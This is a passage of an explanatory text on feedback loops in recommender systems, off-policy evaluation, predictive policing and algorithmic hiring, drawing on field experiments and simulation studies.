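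Field tests also leave out much of the feedback loop that simulations model. Spotify's test used fixed recommendations and Netflix's lasted two months, while Barlacchi and colleagues simulated two years of monthly retraining. The field results can show that a simulation's assumptions don't hold everywhere, but they can't rule out slow drift.

### What exploration is worth

For about a week in spring 2022, a Chinese short-video platform with over 400 million daily users gave a small ranking boost between 1 and 5 a.m. to clips in which celebrities told viewers to get some sleep. The boost applied to a random tenth of users and ended for each user once one of the clips had appeared in their feed. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) analyse the result in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*.

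In a sample of 200,000 users, late-night use was 14.75% higher and total use was 2.2% higher in the group with the boost than in the group without it. Eight weeks after the campaign, late-night use was still 3.6% higher.

Luo and colleagues think the campaign worked as forced exploration. In their account, the recommender had underestimated some users' interest in celebrities, so it seldom showed them celebrity videos and collected too little evidence to correct the mistake. They call this an "inaction zone", and it is similar to the seller being stuck at an uninformative price. The clips supplied the missing evidence, and the recommender then changed what it showed. In support, they found that the categories that gained most in users' feeds tended to be ones that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos before the campaign.

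The experiment gives stronger evidence that use rose than of why it rose. Over the following eight weeks, the share of celebrity videos in users' feeds was only 0.6% higher than in the other group, while the share of games videos was 3.9% higher. People may watch more games videos late at night, in which case staying up later would change their feeds without any discovery about celebrities. Luo and colleagues also can't fully rule out that the clips acted as advertising and made people fonder of the platform, though they point out that time spent on live streams didn't change.

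If their explanation is right, the platform had been losing viewing because its recommender failed to gather evidence that the campaign then provided by accident. Users may not have benefited, since the clips were meant to help them sleep.

Su, Wang and colleagues at Google measured the value of exploration more directly, on a short-video platform that serves billions of people (*Long-Term Value of Exploration*, 2023). They explain that ordinary tests, in which one group of users sees some unfamiliar videos and the other doesn't, miss much of this value. The first group sits through the bad videos, but once the recommender finds a good one, it can show it to both groups. The comparison therefore includes the harm done by the bad videos but leaves out much of the benefit of finding good ones.

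To solve this, the researchers split the videos as well as the users, so that, for example, 5% of users saw only their own 5% of the videos. In one group, the recommender reserved some places for new or little-watched videos. Once a video had received enough positive responses, it no longer qualified for these places and had to compete normally. Over three months, exploration increased the number of videos that reached 10,000 positive responses by 48% and the number that reached 10 million by 54%.

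Su and colleagues hid a random share of videos from some users for four weeks to test whether viewers benefit from a wider choice. The more videos they hid, the more the estimated number of satisfied daily users fell, based on survey responses, and the loss grew over time. This is only indirect evidence that exploration helps viewers, because hiding videos at random isn't quite the reverse of discovering good ones.

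Another of their experiments tested whether exploration produces more useful training data. They trained one model on records from a recommender that explored and another on records from one that didn't, then used both models in the same non-exploring recommender. Users were more satisfied with the model trained on the exploring recommender's records, and the gap kept growing over three months. Because the models differed only in their training data, the gap shows that exploration had produced more useful data.

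Splitting the catalogue can itself reduce how much people watch. *The Price of Isolation* (2026) reports a test in which a platform offered viewers new posts from far fewer creators without changing the recommender. Views of those posts fell by only 1.2%, but the number of stories that people watched to the end fell by 19%. Both of Google's groups had a reduced catalogue, so the comparison between them is fair, but the gain from exploring might differ with the full catalogue.

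Exploration doesn't always reduce engagement in the short term. In a six-week test, Su and colleagues ranked videos using a form of Thompson sampling, which draws each video's score at random from the model's plausible scores for it. The number of satisfied users rose steadily, and users responded positively to 1.25% more topics.

A company that judges its recommender by ordinary short tests may turn exploration off even when it would help in the long run, because nobody counts the value of what the recommender would have learned. The recommender then collects a narrower range of data, which does not improve its performance and, in Google's experiments, made the next model worse.

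### Estimating the results of choices the system did not make

If a recommender makes some of its choices at random and records the probability of each, its log can also show how a different recommender would have done. *Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix* (2026) describes how Netflix uses this method to choose the material that promotes a title. A small share of traffic goes to a recommender that chooses at random with known probabilities. Let $p(a \mid x)$ be the probability that it showed option $a$ to a viewer with characteristics $x$, and $r$ the result, such as 1 for a play and 0 otherwise. The estimated result of a new policy $\pi$, from $n$ records, is

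$$\hat{R}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{p(a_i \mid x_i)}\, r_i.$$

This is the same kind of importance weighting that corrects an active learner's sample. Suppose 1,000 people visit the site, half of them fans of romance, and Netflix wants to know what would happen if it showed everyone a romantic image for a certain film. The random recommender shows that image to fans with probability 0.8 and to other people with probability 0.2:

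| Visitors | Saw the romantic image | Played the film | Weight of each play | Weighted plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 romance fans | 400 | 80 | 1.25 | 100 |
| 500 others | 100 | 5 | 5 | 25 |

A simple count gives 85 plays from 500 showings, or 17%, which is too high because most of the people who saw the image were fans. The weighted total is 125 plays from 1,000 visitors, or 12.5%, which is correct if 20% of fans and 5% of other people would play the film.

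Here too, every option must have had some chance of being chosen, and the estimates become erratic when that chance was very small. A single play of an option that had a probability of 0.001 counts as a thousand plays. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) studies how to set the probabilities to make later estimates as precise as possible. It also notes that firms want the people who see the random choices to have a good experience.

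Companies can limit the effect on users by randomising only a little. The recommender described in *ACT* (2025) places two randomly chosen items in prominent positions for a small fraction of requests, which disturbs users less than shuffling the whole list. Based on Zielnicki and colleagues' figure of 16% for Netflix, giving entirely random recommendations to one user in a hundred would reduce total engagement by roughly 0.16%.

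### Patrols and crime records

Police learn of some crimes from residents' reports and discover others only by being in the area. If a program uses past records to decide where officers go, the crimes they discover there will affect its next prediction.

In 2016, Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested this with PredPol, a commercial program that several American cities used. The program treats crimes somewhat like earthquakes. Its predicted rate for area $r$ at time $t$ is

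$$\lambda_r(t) = \mu_r + \sum_{t_i < t} \theta\,\omega\, e^{-\omega (t - t_i)},$$

where $\mu_r$ is the area's background rate and each recorded crime, at time $t_i$, adds an extra amount that fades with time. The parameter $\theta$ sets the size of this after-effect and $\omega$ the speed at which it fades.

Lum and Isaac ran a predictive policing program on past drug-crime records from Oakland, California. They compared the areas it targeted for patrols with an estimate of where drug users lived, based on public-health data. When they updated the records with the crimes that extra patrols would have discovered, the predictions moved further from estimated drug use, and the program kept targeting the same neighbourhoods.

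Ensign, Friedler and colleagues explain the result with a simple model in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017). An urn holds a red ball for every recorded crime in area A and a black ball for every one in area B. Each day, the police draw a ball, send their only officer to the matching area and put the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, the police add another ball of the same colour.

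If the two areas have equal crime and the urn starts with one ball of each colour, the share of red balls eventually settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%. The police could end up sending the officer to A on nine days out of ten, with records that seem to justify it.

Now suppose an officer discovers a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. If $b$ is the share of black balls, the probability that the next new ball is black is

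$$\frac{0.11\,b}{0.11\,b + 0.10\,(1-b)}.$$

This is 52.4% when $b$ is 50% and 90.8% when $b$ is 90%. It is always higher than the present share, so the share rises towards 100%. In the long run the officer goes only to B, even though B has just 52% of the crime.

When the areas are this similar, however, the loop works very slowly. If the urn starts with 100 balls of each colour and never loses any, B's share typically takes nearly 8,000 years of daily patrols to reach two-thirds, by which time the urn holds about 300,000 balls. The loop works much faster when crime rates differ more or when the program discards old records. Ensign and colleagues simulated two Oakland districts with an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day, and gave every ball a 1% chance of disappearing after each round. Within 1,000 simulated days, nearly all patrols were going to the first district, although it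 had only 57% of the two districts' incidents.

Reports from residents weaken the loop because they come in regardless of where officers patrol. If reports and discoveries count equally and both reflect true crime, the model's formula gives the first district about 60% of patrols in the long run, much closer to the correct 57%. Ensign and colleagues stress that some error remains, but its size in this example suggests that a program relying heavily on accurate reports would do far less harm than one relying on discoveries.

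They also propose a correction that doesn't require changing the program. If police go to A on 90% of days and to B on 10%, the correction discards 90% of the crimes they discover in A and 10% of those in B before updating the records. If crime rates are equal, records from both areas then accumulate at the same pace. When the researchers applied this to PredPol in simulations, its predictions remained noisy but varied around the correct ratio.

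These studies ran models on partly real data and did not observe the loop in an actual police force. The company behind PredPol also objected that its product used reports of crimes such as burglary, not drug offences or arrests. Using such reports would weaken the loop but wouldn't make the records accurate. In 2021, Nil-Jana Akpinar and colleagues used a survey of crime victims in Bogotá to simulate a program that learned only from victims' reports. The program still sent too few patrols to districts where victims reported a smaller share of crimes.

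Evidence from actual use is limited. In 2018, Jeffrey Brantingham and colleagues, a group that included founders of PredPol, published results from a randomised trial of a predictive policing program in Los Angeles. The racial and ethnic make-up of the people arrested didn't differ significantly between days when officers followed the program's predictions and days when they followed human analysts' predictions. This bears on whether the program made arrests more biased than existing practice did, but it doesn't show whether crime records became a less accurate measure of actual crime.

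Whether a policing program gains from such a drift in patrols depends on how the police score it. If they score it by the amount of crime officers discover, and both areas have equal crime, the drift is a by-product that doesn't improve the score. But if they score it by how many of the recorded crimes fall in the areas it picked, the drift can help. When officers patrol only B and nobody reports crimes, every recorded crime is in B, and the program appears to be perfect. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, an incentive to narrow the data would then be present, although a program that only fits past records doesn't act on it.

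### Hiring people to learn about them

An employer that screens applications by computer learns only about the people it interviews. If few past employees came from a certain background, a program trained on past hires has little evidence about similar applicants and may keep rejecting them. This resembles the hot stove effect, but it can arise without an initial bad experience.

Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, treat the choice of whom to interview as a bandit problem. They used applications for professional jobs at a large American company that rejected most applicants on the basis of their CVs. According to MIT Sloan, only 10% of the people it interviewed received an offer. The researchers compared three screening programs:

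- One learned from past applicants and then stayed fixed.
- Another also updated its predictions with the results of new interviews.
- The last updated in the same way and added a bonus for uncertainty to each applicant's score.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 past interviewees with a familiar background received offers, compared with 1 of 20 with an unfamiliar one. A program that uses only averages ranks the familiar background higher, by 10% to 5%. A program that adds a bonus of two standard errors to each average scores the familiar background at 11.9% and the unfamiliar one at 14.7%, so it interviews more people from the second group. If 4 of the next 80 receive offers, the group's average is still 5%, but the smaller uncertainty lowers its score to 9.4%, and the program ranks the familiar background higher again. If 12 of the 80 receive offers, the program has found good candidates that the one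 using only averages would have missed.

The program with the bonus selected a stronger and more diverse group of candidates than the company's own screening had. The two programs without a bonus also selected stronger candidates, but chose far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants. Updating alone didn't prevent this, because a program can update only on the people it has chosen to interview.

The researchers ran the programs on past applications and did not use them to hire anyone. They therefore faced the selective labels problem themselves, since nobody knows whether an applicant the company never interviewed would have received an offer. Their estimates for these applicants depend on assumptions about how the applicants compare with those who were interviewed.

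An ordinary screening program gains nothing by leaving these applicants out of the data, and its predictions would probably improve with the missing results. It passes over unfamiliar applicants because its training rewards the quality of the people it picks today but not what the company could learn from an interview.
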